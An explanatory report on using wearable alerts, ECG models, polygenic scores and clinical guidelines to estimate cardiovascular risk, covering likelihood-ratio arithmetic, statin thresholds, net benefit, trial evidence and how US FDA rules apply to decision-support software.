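Altogether it detected 241 of 585 people with hypertension, a sensitivity of 41.2%, and correctly gave no alert to 1,179 of the 1,278 others, a specificity of 92.3%. *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026) gives the number detected as 214, but that would be 36.6%, so 214 is evidently a misprint of 241. More than half of the 99 false alarms went to people with elevated blood pressure, who may benefit from talking to a doctor anyway.

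The likelihood ratio of each result follows from the feature's sensitivity and specificity:

- with an alert: 0.412 ÷ (1 − 0.923) = 5.35
- without an alert: (1 − 0.412) ÷ 0.923 = 0.64

By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. About 14% of eligible adults under 30 have hypertension without knowing it, so the odds for someone of that age are 0.14 ÷ 0.86, or 0.163. An alert has a likelihood ratio of 5.35, which raises the odds to 0.87, a probability of 0.87 ÷ 1.87, or 47%. At 60 and over, the starting probability is 45%, or odds of 0.82. An alert raises the odds to 4.38 and the probability to 81%. Without an alert, the odds fall only to 0.52, which leaves a 34% chance of hypertension.

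These starting probabilities come from Jordana Cohen and colleagues, who modelled in JAMA in February 2026 what the feature would do across the US population. They applied Apple's accuracy figures to 3,983 participants in a national health survey, who represented 127 million adults eligible to use the feature (HCPLive, *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance*). University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability* adds results by ethnicity.

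| Group | Probability of hypertension before | After an alert | Without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| All eligible adults | about 29% | 69% | 21% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |

If all 127 million people wore the watch for a month, about 15 million people with hypertension would get an alert, 22 million with hypertension would not, and 7 million without hypertension would get a false alert.

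The differences between the rows reflect how common undiagnosed hypertension is in each group, because the model uses the same sensitivity and specificity for everyone. Apple's data suggest that both vary with age. After adjustment for other differences, sensitivity in people under 60 was 0.69 times that in older people, and specificity was 1.09 times as high. If the watch detected 52% of hypertension in people over 60 with a specificity of 86%, which is consistent with those ratios, the likelihood ratio of an alert would be 3.7. The 81% in the table would then fall to about 75%, so the table's main conclusion would hold, but its percentages are only approximate.

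Multiplying the ratios month after month would also be a mistake. In a two-year study described in the FDA summary, 187 people without hypertension went through six separate 30-day windows, and about 14% received at least one alert. If each month had carried an independent 7.7% chance of a false alarm, the figure would have been 38%. False alarms therefore seem to cluster in the same people, probably because some lasting feature of their pulse waves resembles hypertension. People whose hypertension is missed one month may well be missed again in later months. A program that applied the ratio of 0.64 for each of six months without an alert would cut a 60-year-old's probability of hypertension from 45% to 5%, which the evidence doesn't justify.

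### False reassurance and the case for any alert

Adam Bress, the senior author of the JAMA analysis, told University of Utah Health that if the feature gets people to have their blood pressure measured with a cuff, "that's a good thing". On this view, the low sensitivity hardly matters, because the feature costs a watch owner nothing extra and none of the 241 people it detected had been diagnosed before.

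The argument works for people who get an alert. Those who don't may put off a cuff measurement they would otherwise have had, and the lack of an alert is least reassuring for older people, who are the most likely to have hypertension. The FDA's summary states that people who get no notification may still have hypertension, and Apple reminds users of this during set-up. Cohen's figures are calculated from a survey, so they can't show how many people ignore the reminder. Live in the Future quotes a January 2026 editorial in the journal Hypertension that called the feature "not suitable for large-scale, reliable hypertension screening". That criticism is right if the watch replaces routine checks, which US guidelines recommend every year from the age of 40, but it matters less if people keep having them.

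Another objection is that people who get alerts would compete for appointments with patients who are already ill. In *How Good is the Apple Watch at Detecting Hypertension?*, Folmsbee, a primary care provider in Chicago, imagines 10 million users, 20% of whom have undiagnosed hypertension. The watch would correctly alert 820,000 of the users and falsely alert 640,000. Folmsbee concludes that the exact accuracy "does not matter". This goes too far, since a specificity of 85% would nearly double the false alarms. But a health system that encourages people to use the feature needs a plan for those who get alerts. The alert already advises users to measure their blood pressure at home for seven days, and a clinic that asked for those readings before booking a visit could filter out many false alarms.

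A watch's alert needs careful confirmation, because a single clinic reading also misses many cases of hypertension. Google tested its system on 196 people who also wore a 24-hour blood pressure cuff. The watch had a sensitivity of 65.8% and an ordinary clinic cuff 55.3%, both with a specificity of 90%. These percentages, combined with the reported predictive values, imply that 76 participants had hypertension, of whom the watch found 50 and the clinic cuff 42. *智能手表也能检测高血压了* (赵, 2026) reports that the difference was not statistically significant. Google's higher sensitivity doesn't prove that its watch is better than Apple's, since the two studies used different reference measurements and different participants. Because the clinic cuff missed 34 of the 76 cases, a normal clinic reading is a poor reason to dismiss an alert. Bress recommends a careful reading in the clinic and then, where appropriate,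 home or 24-hour monitoring.

Suppose Peter wears an Apple Watch that can alert him to possible hypertension. His blood pressure at the clinic was a little high, so his doctor might put the chance of hypertension at 50% before looking at the watch. An alert would raise it to 84%, and no alert would lower it to 39%. The doctor should ask for home blood pressure readings in either case. The alerts are more useful for someone who hasn't seen a doctor in years.

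An alert should also not feed directly into Peter's heart-risk estimate, because the PREVENT equations need a systolic pressure and the watch doesn't supply one. A co-pilot can use the alert to suggest a cuff measurement and then enter the measured value into the equations.

### Hidden heart disease in an electrocardiogram

A standard hospital ECG uses ten electrodes to record the heart's electrical activity from 12 angles, usually for ten seconds. Doctors read it for rhythm problems and signs of a heart attack. A trained model can also detect structural heart disease that doctors normally need an ultrasound scan to diagnose.

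The developers collect ECGs from patients who had a scan at about the same time and label each ECG with the scan's finding. The model receives the voltages as a series of numbers. Its first layers respond to simple shapes, such as a steep slope or a flattened wave, and later layers combine these across beats and angles. During training, the software compares each output with the label and adjusts the model to reduce the error. Because the labels come from scans, the model can learn patterns that cardiologists never learned to see. For example, thickened heart muscle can increase the voltages and change the wave that appears as the heart recovers between beats. The model can also learn shortcuts, such as relying on features typical of older patients or of one hospital's machines.

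Viz HCM, an FDA-authorised product, analyses 12-lead ECGs for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle, and shows clinicians the trace along with its result. The FDA summary gives a sensitivity of 68.4% and a specificity of 99.1%, so a flag multiplies the odds of disease by about 76, which makes it far stronger evidence than a watch alert. But because only about one person in 500 has the condition, the positive predictive value is 13.7%, meaning that about six out of seven people referred for a scan would not have it. Among 100,000 patients, the software would flag 137 of the 200 who have the disease and roughly 900 who don't.

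A doctor can't easily check the model's reasoning from the trace, because people may not recognise the pattern, but she can order the scan. With rhythm disorders, she can often settle the question from the trace. *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts* followed 3,820 people with hypertension in Japan who used a home ECG monitor for three months. AF, or atrial fibrillation, is an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The device notified 1,700 of them of possible AF at least once, and doctors who examined the recordings confirmed it in 220, or 13%. The doctors could reach a different conclusion for most of the people notified because they had the raw signal and knew how to read it.

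That work doesn't scale easily. According to *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?*, about half a billion smartwatches worldwide have PPG sensors, and offering ECG monitoring to everyone who gets an irregular-rhythm notification would generate vast amounts of data to analyse.

### Disease now or disease later

The hypertension notification and Viz HCM are both diagnostic. To test a prognostic model, researchers must record the signal from people who don't have the disease, then wait to see who develops it.

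Descriptions of these products often confuse detecting a disease with predicting it. Apple calls its software's output a hypertension risk score, although the study compared it with blood pressure during the same 30 days. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA clears Apple Watch algorithm for detecting hypertension* describes users as showing "early signs of developing hypertension", but the people the feature correctly flags already have hypertension. *The wearable on your wrist can predict blood pressure crisis events* (Sarwar, 2026) reports research on actual prediction, which aims to anticipate episodes of dangerously high blood pressure up to three days ahead.

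The confusion also occurs in research. *Evaluation of cardiovascular risk using smartwatch-measured pulse wave velocity in China* examined how fast the pulse travels through the arteries of smartwatch users, who reported on a questionnaire whether they had conditions such as coronary heart disease or a past stroke. The study compared a current measurement with existing disease, although "risk" in the title suggests future disease. A stroke, or the drugs prescribed after it, might have altered the arteries. The smartwatch study of "heart age" has a similar limit, since it tested the model against arterial stiffness measured at the same visit and blood pressure measured during the same period of home monitoring.

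Even in a study with years of follow-up, a model that seems to predict disease may be detecting disease that people already have. Suppose an ECG model flags 100 people with no recorded heart failure, and 20 of them are diagnosed with it within a year. If a scan on the first day would have found a weak heart in 15 of those 20, the model mostly detected disease that the clinic had missed. The difference affects what the AI should suggest, because someone who may be ill now needs a confirmatory test soon, while someone who is well but at high risk may need a preventive drug or closer monitoring. Buyers should therefore ask vendors when the developers measured the outcome and whether they first tested everyone for existing disease.

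### Missing data, skin tone and new versions

The Apple study required at least 15 days of usable data per person, and the feature sends no notification if it has too little. The absence of a notification can therefore mean either that the software found no signs of hypertension or that it couldn't make an assessment. The *Review Summary* (2026) from Japan's regulator, the PMDA, separates the two. Of 1,942 participants, 83 had too little watch data, and 15 of those had hypertension. The regulator counted the 15 as missed cases and left the other 68 out of the specificity calculation, which made little difference to the sensitivity (41.3%) or specificity (92.2%). The distinction can matter for an individual patient, so a co-pilot should display "not enough data" separately from "no alert".

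Apple's analysis also excluded 366 of the 2,229 people enrolled, because of insufficient data from the watch or the cuff or major breaches of the study's rules. Apple's percentages imply that about 337 participants had one of the two darkest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, and that only about 227 of them remained in the analysis. About a third of this group was therefore excluded, compared with 14% of everyone else. Dark skin absorbs more light and can weaken a PPG signal, but Apple's paper doesn't break down the reasons for exclusion by skin type, so missing cuff readings could be the cause. The table with these percentages also has at least one error, since it implies that more women were analysed than enrolled.

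The study was too small to show that the feature works equally well across skin tones or in Asian and non-Asian participants. Among those who remained, the FDA summary reports "no clinically meaningful difference" by skin tone. Sensitivity in people with lighter skin was 1.11 times that in people with the two darkest types (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.47). This is compatible with equal performance, but also with, for example, 42% sensitivity in people with lighter skin and 29% in those with the darkest types. The summary describes results for Asian participants as "on par" with the rest after adjustment, but the estimated sensitivity was 1.42 times as high in non-Asian participants (interval 0.86 to 2.35).

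Updates can also change the feature's accuracy. It doesn't learn continuously from its users, but the FDA approved a plan that lets Apple retrain the model, change the rule for sending alerts, require less data and use demographic information as an input. Apple must first show that the new version performs no worse than the original, within a set margin. When Apple tests a new watch, participants wear the old and new watches on opposite wrists and swap them on day 15. Christoffel (2026), in *watchOS 27 could make Apple Watch's important new health feature even better*, reported in August that an upgrade was under FDA review.

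The likelihood ratios of 5.35 and 0.64 apply to the version Apple tested in 2025. A co-pilot that receives these alerts should record the software version with each alert and use the ratios for that version. If Apple adds age as an input, the calculation will also have to change, because a doctor who starts from the 45% probability typical of people over 60 and multiplies the odds by a ratio that already reflects the patient's age would count age twice.

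## Turning a risk estimate into a suggested preventive measure

Peter's doctor could now have a clinical risk of 4%, a genetic score that might raise it to 5.6% or 7%, and perhaps an alert from his watch. She can't base a recommendation on these until someone decides how much risk justifies treatment. At NHS health checks, people become eligible for a statin at a ten-year risk of 10%, while US doctors consider one from 3%. The two countries use different equations, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Setting a threshold means weighing the benefit of treatment against its harm, its cost and the patient's wishes.

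### Where the 3% threshold comes from

The number needed to treat (NNT) is the number of people who must take a drug for one of them to avoid an event. In the US lipid guideline that Peter's doctor follows, Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues (2026) compared the NNT with the number who must take a statin for one extra person to develop diabetes. For a moderate-intensity statin, which lowers LDL by 30% to 49%, the two numbers are equal at a ten-year risk of about 3%. Above that risk, the statin prevents more heart attacks and strokes than it causes cases of diabetes.

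They assumed that the statin prevents 35% of events. At a risk of 3%, the NNT is 1 ÷ (0.03 × 0.35), or 95, which implies that the drug causes diabetes in about one person in 95 over ten years. The threshold is then:

threshold = chance of harm ÷ share of events prevented = (1 ÷ 95) ÷ 0.35 = 3%

High-intensity statins prevent more events, an assumed 45%, but also cause more diabetes, which puts their threshold at about 7%.

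Small changes in these inputs would change whether Peter's risk is above the threshold. If the drug prevents only a quarter of events, as assumed for Peter so far, the threshold rises to 4.2%, just above his risk. If his blood sugar is normal, the threshold falls, because nearly everyone who develops diabetes on a statin already had prediabetes. The calculation also treats a new case of diabetes as equal to a heart attack or stroke, although Blumenthal and colleagues acknowledge that it is not equally serious. Someone who considers a heart attack three times as bad as diabetes would put the threshold at 1%.

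The guideline panel also considered how many people each threshold would affect. The older US equations with a 5% threshold identified 26 million adults for a discussion about statins, and the PREVENT equations with a 3% threshold identify 25 million. PREVENT typically gives a person a risk estimate 40% to 50% lower than the older equations do, so a co-pilot that combined PREVENT with the old thresholds would miss many patients. *Updated Guidelines on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (White, 2026) notes that 9 of the 33 guideline authors have relevant financial ties to industry. The panel's rules required members to abstain from votes on sections that their ties might affect.

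Patients can reasonably have their own thresholds. Suppose Peter dislikes pills and would take a statin for ten years only if it gave him at least a one-in-50 chance of avoiding an event. If the statin prevents a quarter of events, his threshold is a ten-year risk of 8%, and he would decline it even at a risk of 7%. The guideline's checklist for the discussion includes cost, convenience and the patient's values, information the software usually lacks.

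### Net benefit

A threshold also makes it possible to judge whether one prediction model leads to better decisions than another. Decision-curve analysis does this by calculating each model's net benefit at a threshold t:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here N is the number of people assessed. True positives are people above the threshold who later have an event, and false positives are people above it who don't. The last factor is the weight of a false positive relative to a true positive. At a threshold of 10%, it is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one ninth, because a doctor who starts treatment at 10% risk is willing to treat nine people who would have stayed well for each one who would have had an event. At the US threshold of 3%, it is about one thirty-second.

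Hingorani, who is sceptical about genetic scores, reanalysed one study and found that a clinical model with a 10% threshold flagged 60% of the people who later developed coronary disease or had a stroke, and 24% of those who didn't. Adding a polygenic score changed these figures to 61% and 23%. His results imply about 8,000 events per 100,000 people.

| Policy | True positives per 100,000 | False positives per 100,000 | Net benefit per 100,000 |
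|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | 8,000 | 92,000 | −2,222 |
| Use the clinical model | 4,800 | 22,080 | 2,347 |
| Add the polygenic score | 4,880 | 21,160 | 2,529 |

The score adds as much benefit as finding 182 more future cases per 100,000 people without any extra false positives. Because the false positive rates are rounded, the true gain could be between about 80 and 280.

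Hingorani summarises the same data as 17 more events prevented per 100,000 people tested, or one per 5,882. He assumes that statins prevent a fifth of events and counts only the extra cases found. His figure therefore excludes the benefit of sparing 920 people an unnecessary drug, which accounts for more than half of the score's net benefit. Even with that benefit included, a health system would have to test about 2,700 people to gain the equivalent of one prevented event, and the formula leaves out the cost of the tests.

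### What the guideline suggests for Peter

Blumenthal and colleagues divide adults aged 30 to 79 without cardiovascular disease into four categories. The table applies to people whose LDL is between 70 and 189 mg/dL, as Peter's is.

| Ten-year PREVENT risk | Category | Suggested measure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | Low | Advice on diet and exercise; a moderate-intensity statin is reasonable if LDL is at least 160 mg/dL or, under age 60, if the 30-year risk is at least 10% |
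| 3% to under 5% | Borderline | A moderate-intensity statin is reasonable after a discussion |
| 5% to under 10% | Intermediate | At least a moderate-intensity statin |
| 10% or more | High | A high-intensity statin |

The guideline lists high polygenic risk, "if measured", among the risk enhancers, but doesn't endorse multiplying it into the PREVENT estimate. Its section on polygenic scores contains no formal recommendation, and it advises considering risk enhancers "more qualitatively". Blumenthal and colleagues also caution that researchers haven't yet shown that most enhancers improve PREVENT's predictions. The study of nearly 60,000 people described earlier is evidence that a polygenic score does improve them, but it doesn't change what the guideline recommends.

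A co-pilot that follows the guideline should therefore show Peter's doctor "4%, borderline, high polygenic risk favours treatment". Displaying "7%, intermediate, start a statin" would present the vendor's calculation as the guideline's advice. Peter might get a statin either way, but the first message makes it easier for him to decline.

The difference is larger for someone with a low score. At the 5th percentile, multiplication would lower Peter's estimated risk from 4% to 1.9% and take him out of the range for a statin. The guideline warns against reassuring patients in this way, because a low result on one score doesn't guarantee a low genetic risk. In effect, a score can be a reason for treatment but not a reason against it. This protects patients from a misleading low score, but testing more people will also lead to more prescriptions.

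Mayo Clinic's *Coronary Heart Disease* describes how eMERGE, a US research network, combines the older risk equations with a polygenic score and uses 7.5% as its threshold for action. That is roughly equivalent to 5% on PREVENT. A developer who applied the 7.5% threshold to Peter's PREVENT-based estimate of 7% would wrongly place him below the threshold for action.

### From one in 100 to one in 57

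If Peter's ten-year risk is 4%, a statin that cuts it by a quarter lowers it by 1 percentage point, so the NNT over ten years is 100. If his risk is 7%, the statin lowers it by 1.75 points and the NNT is 57. The table also includes a risk of 5.6%, which is probably the better estimate for Peter, and the guideline's more favourable assumption about the drug.

| Ten-year risk without a statin | NNT if the drug prevents 25% of events | NNT if it prevents 35% |
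|---|---|---|
| 3% | 133 | 95 |
| 4% | 100 | 71 |
| 5.6% | 71 | 51 |
| 7% | 57 | 41 |
| 10% | 40 | 29 |

Peter's genes for heart disease probably don't much change his risk of getting diabetes from the drug, so a higher starting risk of heart disease improves the balance of benefit to harm. Even at a starting risk of 7%, though, 56 of every 57 people would take a pill for ten years without avoiding an event.

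Statins may also work better in people with a high genetic risk. Banjer cites an analysis of four statin trials in which the drugs cut coronary events by 13% in people at low genetic risk, 29% at intermediate risk and 48% at high risk. If the 48% reduction applied to Peter, whose risk is 7%, the NNT would be 30. But a co-pilot should not use 48% as its default, because the score in that analysis used only 27 variants and the researchers applied it to trials designed for another purpose.

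### When a calcium scan could change the choice

A CT scan can show calcium in Peter's coronary arteries, a sign that disease has already begun. Blumenthal and colleagues recommend the scan for people at intermediate risk, and selected people at borderline risk, if the treatment decision is still uncertain. The result is a score in Agatston units. A score above 0 favours a statin, especially if it is 100 or more, or in the top quarter for the patient's age, sex and race. With a score of 0, a patient who would rather avoid the drug can reasonably wait and repeat the scan in three to seven years. The option to wait doesn't apply to smokers, people over 40 with diabetes, or those with very high cholesterol or a strong family history of early heart disease.

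In observational studies, as many as 40% of people at intermediate risk had a score of 0, and about 25% had a score of at least 100. The scan is therefore often a clearer guide than the risk estimate. It is most useful for Peter if he is undecided. If he already wants a statin, or would refuse one whatever the result, the scan would expose him to a small dose of radiation, cost him $50 to $250 and possibly reveal an incidental finding, such as a lung nodule, without affecting his decision.

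A calcium score of 0 doesn't cancel a high genetic risk, because plaque can be present without calcium. Among people aged 50 to 64 without symptoms, a Miami study found such plaque in 16% of those with a score of 0, and a larger Swedish study found it in 5.5%. The guideline lists a strong family history, but not a high polygenic score, as a reason not to rely on a 0. The co-pilot should show the doctor both results and let her weigh them.

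Once Peter takes a statin, the software should stop suggesting calcium scans. Statins often raise the calcium score even as they stabilise plaque, so a higher score could be mistaken for a sign that the drug isn't working.

Software can also look for calcium on chest scans that patients had for other reasons. In one project, researchers told patients and their clinicians about calcium that a deep-learning algorithm had found, and 51.2% of those patients received a statin prescription, compared with 6.9% under usual care. But these scans can miss up to 24% of cases, so a negative result does not justify withholding a statin.

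### Whether acting on genetic risk helps

So far, the case for using Peter's genetic score rests on arithmetic. A randomized trial can test whether people who learn their genetic risk do better than people who don't. *Design of a randomized controlled trial of disclosing genomic risk* (Kullo, Jouni and colleagues, 2015) sets out the plan for MI-GENES, whose main outcome was LDL cholesterol. The trial's score used 28 variants not associated with blood pressure or cholesterol, which reduces the risk of counting inherited high cholesterol twice.

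*Electronic health record access by patients as an indicator of information seeking* describes a study of 203 white Minnesotans aged 45 to 65 with a ten-year coronary risk of 5% to 20%. Some learned only their conventional risk, and others also learned their genetic risk. *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action* reports that after six months, 39% of those who knew their genetic risk had started a statin, compared with 22% of the others. Average LDL was 96.5 mg/dL in the group that knew their genetic risk and 105.9 mg/dL in the other group.

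*Effect of disclosing a polygenic risk score for coronary heart disease* (Naderian, Hamed and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up of the participants about ten years later. Those who had learned their genetic risk seemed to have had fewer major cardiovascular events. Banjer urges caution because the trial was small, the events were few and the analysis was not part of the original plan. The LDL difference supports that caution, since a gap of 9.4 mg/dL (0.24 mmol/L) should prevent only about 7% of events. If ten of the roughly 100 people in the group with higher LDL had an event, we would expect nine or ten in the other group. Longer statin use could have widened the gap, but a large difference in events would probably be mostly chance.

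Genetic risk information doesn't seem to change how people live. Halmesvaara, Lonna and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of supplementing traditional risk information with polygenic risk score*, randomly assigned 3,177 Finns to receive online estimates of their risk of diabetes and heart disease, with or without a polygenic score. About 11 weeks later, the two groups reported nearly the same average physical activity and alcohol consumption, and identical scores for fruit and vegetables. Nineteen of 216 people who received the genetic information had sought medical care because of their results, compared with 17 of 205 who didn't. Most participants had stopped answering surveys by then, and the comparison of care-seeking is too small to rule out a difference of about five percentage points in either direction.

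Most other evidence is consistent with this. The British INFORM trial found no meaningful improvement in behaviour, and *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action* cites a meta-analysis of trials that found no significant effect on smoking, diet or exercise. Antoun and colleagues, however, cite a meta-analysis in which people who learned they had a high genetic risk were more likely to adopt healthy habits. Halmesvaara and colleagues note that support for such an effect has come mainly from non-randomized studies. Peter's score is therefore better used to inform the decision about a statin than to motivate him to exercise.

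### Risk-based breast screening and the Estonian trial

WISDOM compared risk-based breast cancer screening with annual mammograms in women aged 40 to 74. In the risk-based group, researchers used clinical and genetic information, including polygenic scores, to decide when and how often each woman should be screened. *Integrating breast cancer polygenic risk scores at scale in the WISDOM Study* lists advanced cancers and biopsies as the trial's two main outcomes.

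The trial randomly assigned 28,372 women and followed them for a median of 5.1 years, according to PcMED Project's *RCT Results*. Cancers of stage IIB or higher occurred at 30 per 100,000 woman-years with risk-based screening and 48 with annual screening, which implies roughly 22 and 35 cancers. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 40 fewer to 4 more per 100,000 woman-years with risk-based screening, which meets the trial's standard for showing that it was no worse. *UCSF Study Finds a Better Way to Screen for Breast Cancer* (Fernandez, 2025), an article from the university that coordinated the trial, says the approach "can lower the chance of more advanced cancers", but the data don't establish this.

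In the WISDOM trial, risk-based screening didn't reduce biopsies, though the researchers had hoped it would. It did reduce mammograms, especially among women at lower risk, according to Céline Gounder's *A New Era for Breast Cancer Screening*. Gounder adds that many women didn't follow their assigned schedule. This makes the two groups more alike, which makes it easier to conclude that one approach is no worse than the other. The trial tested the risk-based approach as a whole, so it can't show how much the polygenic score contributed.

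No completed trial has shown that prescribing statins on the basis of a polygenic score prevents heart attacks. *Pragmatic trial assessing polygenic risk driven statin therapy for cardiovascular disease prevention* (Voit, Elken and colleagues, 2026) describes EE-PRS, an Estonian trial designed to test this. The target enrolment is 2,700 people whose coronary scores are in the top 20%. Participants are men aged 45 to 80 and women aged 55 to 80, with no diagnosed cardiovascular disease or recent statin use. Half receive 20 mg of rosuvastatin a day and half usual care. The main outcome is the time to a first major cardiovascular event. The trial began in March 2025 and should end in March 2031.

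Participants in the usual-care group know they have a high score and may ask for a statin themselves, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Their doctors don't know their patients are in the trial. Because everyone enrolled has a high score, the trial can't show whether the score selects patients better than age or clinical risk would. A good result would show that statins help people with high scores, but statins might help people of the same age with average scores nearly as much.

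### Whom to test

Supporters and critics of genetic testing give almost the same estimate of the benefit of testing everyone. The supporters' modelling that Antoun and colleagues cite gives one extra event prevented per 5,750 people, and Hingorani gives one per 5,882. They disagree about the supporters' much better figure of one per 340 for testing only people whose clinical risk is 5% to 10%.

Part of that gain comes from prescribing more statins. Everyone in the tested group starts below the British threshold of 10%, so a genetic score can only add people to treatment. A fair comparison would be to lower the clinical threshold until the same number of extra people received a statin, then count the events prevented. In the US, where doctors already recommend statins from a risk of 5%, the score would matter more for people at 3% to 5%, such as Peter.

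Hingorani describes such a comparison for breast cancer. One model estimated that offering mammograms to women in their forties with polygenic scores in the top fifth would prevent 102 deaths a year, but this would require genetic tests for more than four million women. Lowering the screening age for everyone from 50 to 48 would prevent a similar number of deaths without genetic tests.

His reanalysis of the British pilot is less conclusive. The score moved about 42 of the 836 participants above the statin threshold and the same number below it. If the true risk was 12% in those moved above it and 8% in those moved below it, and statins prevent a quarter of events, giving statins to the first group instead of the second would prevent 42 × 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.42 more events, or one per 2,000 people tested. The benefit depends on that difference in true risk, which can't be calculated from the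 pilot's counts.

The British GENVASC study provides some evidence that the difference is real. Adding a polygenic score to QRISK2 helped it flag more future cases among people aged 40 to 54. Banjer reports that, across all ages, the share of future cases flagged rose from 61.5% to 68.7%. To calculate the net benefit, a buyer would also need to know how many more people the combined model flagged who did not go on to have an event.

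### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a real abnormality that would never have harmed the patient. It differs from a false positive, where the abnormality isn't there, so a more accurate test doesn't prevent it. In the Swedish study of coronary scans, 42% of people aged 50 to 64 without symptoms had plaque. Most people with a risk like Peter's will not have a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, yet a sensitive enough scan could lead doctors to diagnose many of them with heart disease.

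When a treated patient stays well, nobody can tell whether the treatment prevented harm or the patient was overdiagnosed, so researchers can estimate overdiagnosis only by comparing groups. Suppose intensive screening finds 60 cancers in one group and ordinary screening finds 40 in a similar group, but after many years both groups have had the same number of advanced cancers and deaths. Some or all of the extra 20 cancers were probably overdiagnosed.

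Overdiagnosis can also make a risk model look better than it is. If a co-pilot's advice leads to more scans for people with high scores, doctors will find more disease in them, including disease that would never have caused symptoms. The extra diagnoses then seem to confirm the scores. Evaluations of a co-pilot should therefore count heart attacks, advanced cancers (as WISDOM did) and deaths, rather than diagnoses.

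## Determining whether US device law applies to the software

In the United States, software meant to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease is a medical device, and the FDA oversees medical devices. But Congress exempted some clinical decision support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, so a doctor may be using software that no regulator has examined. The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in its guidance on decision support, which it issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued on 29 January with a minor correction. The guidance isn't binding, so a developer can take another approach that satisfies the statute.

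### The four criteria

The exemption applies to each function of a product separately, and a function must meet all four criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
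3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, because the developer doesn't intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

Software that applies the US lipid guideline to Peter could meet all four criteria. It uses his age, a blood pressure reading and laboratory results from his record, all of which the FDA counts as medical information. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a tool that lists suitable cholesterol-lowering drugs for a clinician to consider. To let the doctor review the advice, the software should identify the guideline, show how Peter's values match its rules and point out any missing values.

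The reviewer doesn't have to be a doctor, because the FDA's definition of a health care professional covers anyone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide health care, including nurses, pharmacists and technologists. State law determines whether a pharmacist may then prescribe the statin.

Software that advises patients or their carers falls outside the exemption, even if it gives the same advice as software for doctors. An app that told Peter to consider a statin would be a device, although under other policies the FDA chooses not to regulate some low-risk apps. CV Wizard, the heart-risk tool described earlier, printed advice for both the clinician and the patient, so the developer of a similar tool should assess the patient's page separately.

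### Single results and patterns

Most genomic and sensor tools fail the first criterion because the FDA interprets "pattern" broadly, as "multiple, sequential, or repeated measurements". A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor worn on the body, are a pattern. An ECG waveform is also a pattern, whereas a clinician's note that the ECG shows atrial fibrillation is medical information.

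Genetic data count as patterns because of how laboratories produce them. A sequencing machine detects fluorescent signals from tagged DNA, and software converts the signals into a sequence of letters. The FDA treats both the sequence and the variant file, which lists the places where a person's DNA differs from the reference sequence, as patterns. Software that reads Peter's variant file to look for familial hypercholesterolaemia or calculate his polygenic score is therefore a device, even if it shows the doctor every step of the calculation.

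Software can be exempt from device law when it uses a genetic result that someone else has already interpreted. One of the FDA's exempt examples uses the BRCA1 status in a patient's medical record to suggest more frequent mammograms, because harmful variants in this gene greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. A tool that worked out the BRCA1 status from a variant file would be a device, even if it gave the same advice.

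It is less clear whether device law applies to a co-pilot that takes Peter's polygenic percentile from a laboratory report. The FDA accepts medical information only if well-understood sources support its relevance to the patient's care. It treats a heart-risk calculator that uses genomic data without "established relevance" as a device. A co-pilot that shows the percentile as a risk enhancer, as the lipid guideline does, has a reasonable case for exemption. One that uses the percentile to multiply Peter's risk from 4% to 7% goes beyond the guideline and has a much weaker case.

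The Apple hypertension feature on Peter's watch analyses pulse waves, so it is a device, but a co-pilot that receives an alert and suggests a cuff measurement is using a finished result. The FDA generally accepts a device's results as medical information if they are used consistently with the device's labelling. For this type of notification software, the labelling must warn users not to rule out follow-up just because the software found nothing. A co-pilot that cancelled Peter's blood pressure check after a month without an alert would contradict that warning.

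The FDA acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous measurements, and its examples show only roughly where the boundary lies. The FDA treats five consecutive intervals between heartbeats as a pattern, along with hourly readings of heart rate and blood oxygen, but not average daily steps. It seems that daily heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure readings from a wearable aren't a pattern either, because the FDA gives other reasons for regulating a tool that uses them. A developer might therefore try to avoid regulation by feeding a co-pilot daily averages. But the software that calculates those averages from the sensor's signal may itself be a device if it does so for a medical purpose.

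### One recommendation or several

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a clinician a single recommendation failed the third criterion. This gave developers a reason to pad a good recommendation with options that no doctor would choose. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* describes the 2026 policy on single recommendations as one of the more important changes. Such software is still technically a device, but if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now exercises enforcement discretion, meaning it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules.

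The guidance doesn't specify who decides whether only one option is appropriate, so the developer makes the first judgement. At a ten-year risk of 12%, the lipid guideline recommends a high-intensity statin, so a co-pilot that suggests one has a good claim to enforcement discretion. Peter's risk is 4%, and the guideline leaves the choice to him and his doctor. "Start a statin" would therefore be hard to defend as the only appropriate option, but a list that included waiting or a calcium scan would avoid the problem.

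Enforcement discretion also offers less security than an exemption, because the exemption is in the statute, while the FDA can change its enforcement policy by revising the guidance. According to an article in the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance relaxes some positions that the FDA had defended only a year earlier, when it rejected a petition in January 2025. A future FDA could tighten them again just as quickly. The health secretary can also end the exemption for a type of software by formal order if that software is reasonably likely to cause serious harm.

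In 2022, the FDA listed urgent decisions as a reason for failing the third criterion. It no longer does, and the correction of 29 January removed leftover references to them. But tools for urgent decisions still fail the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice.

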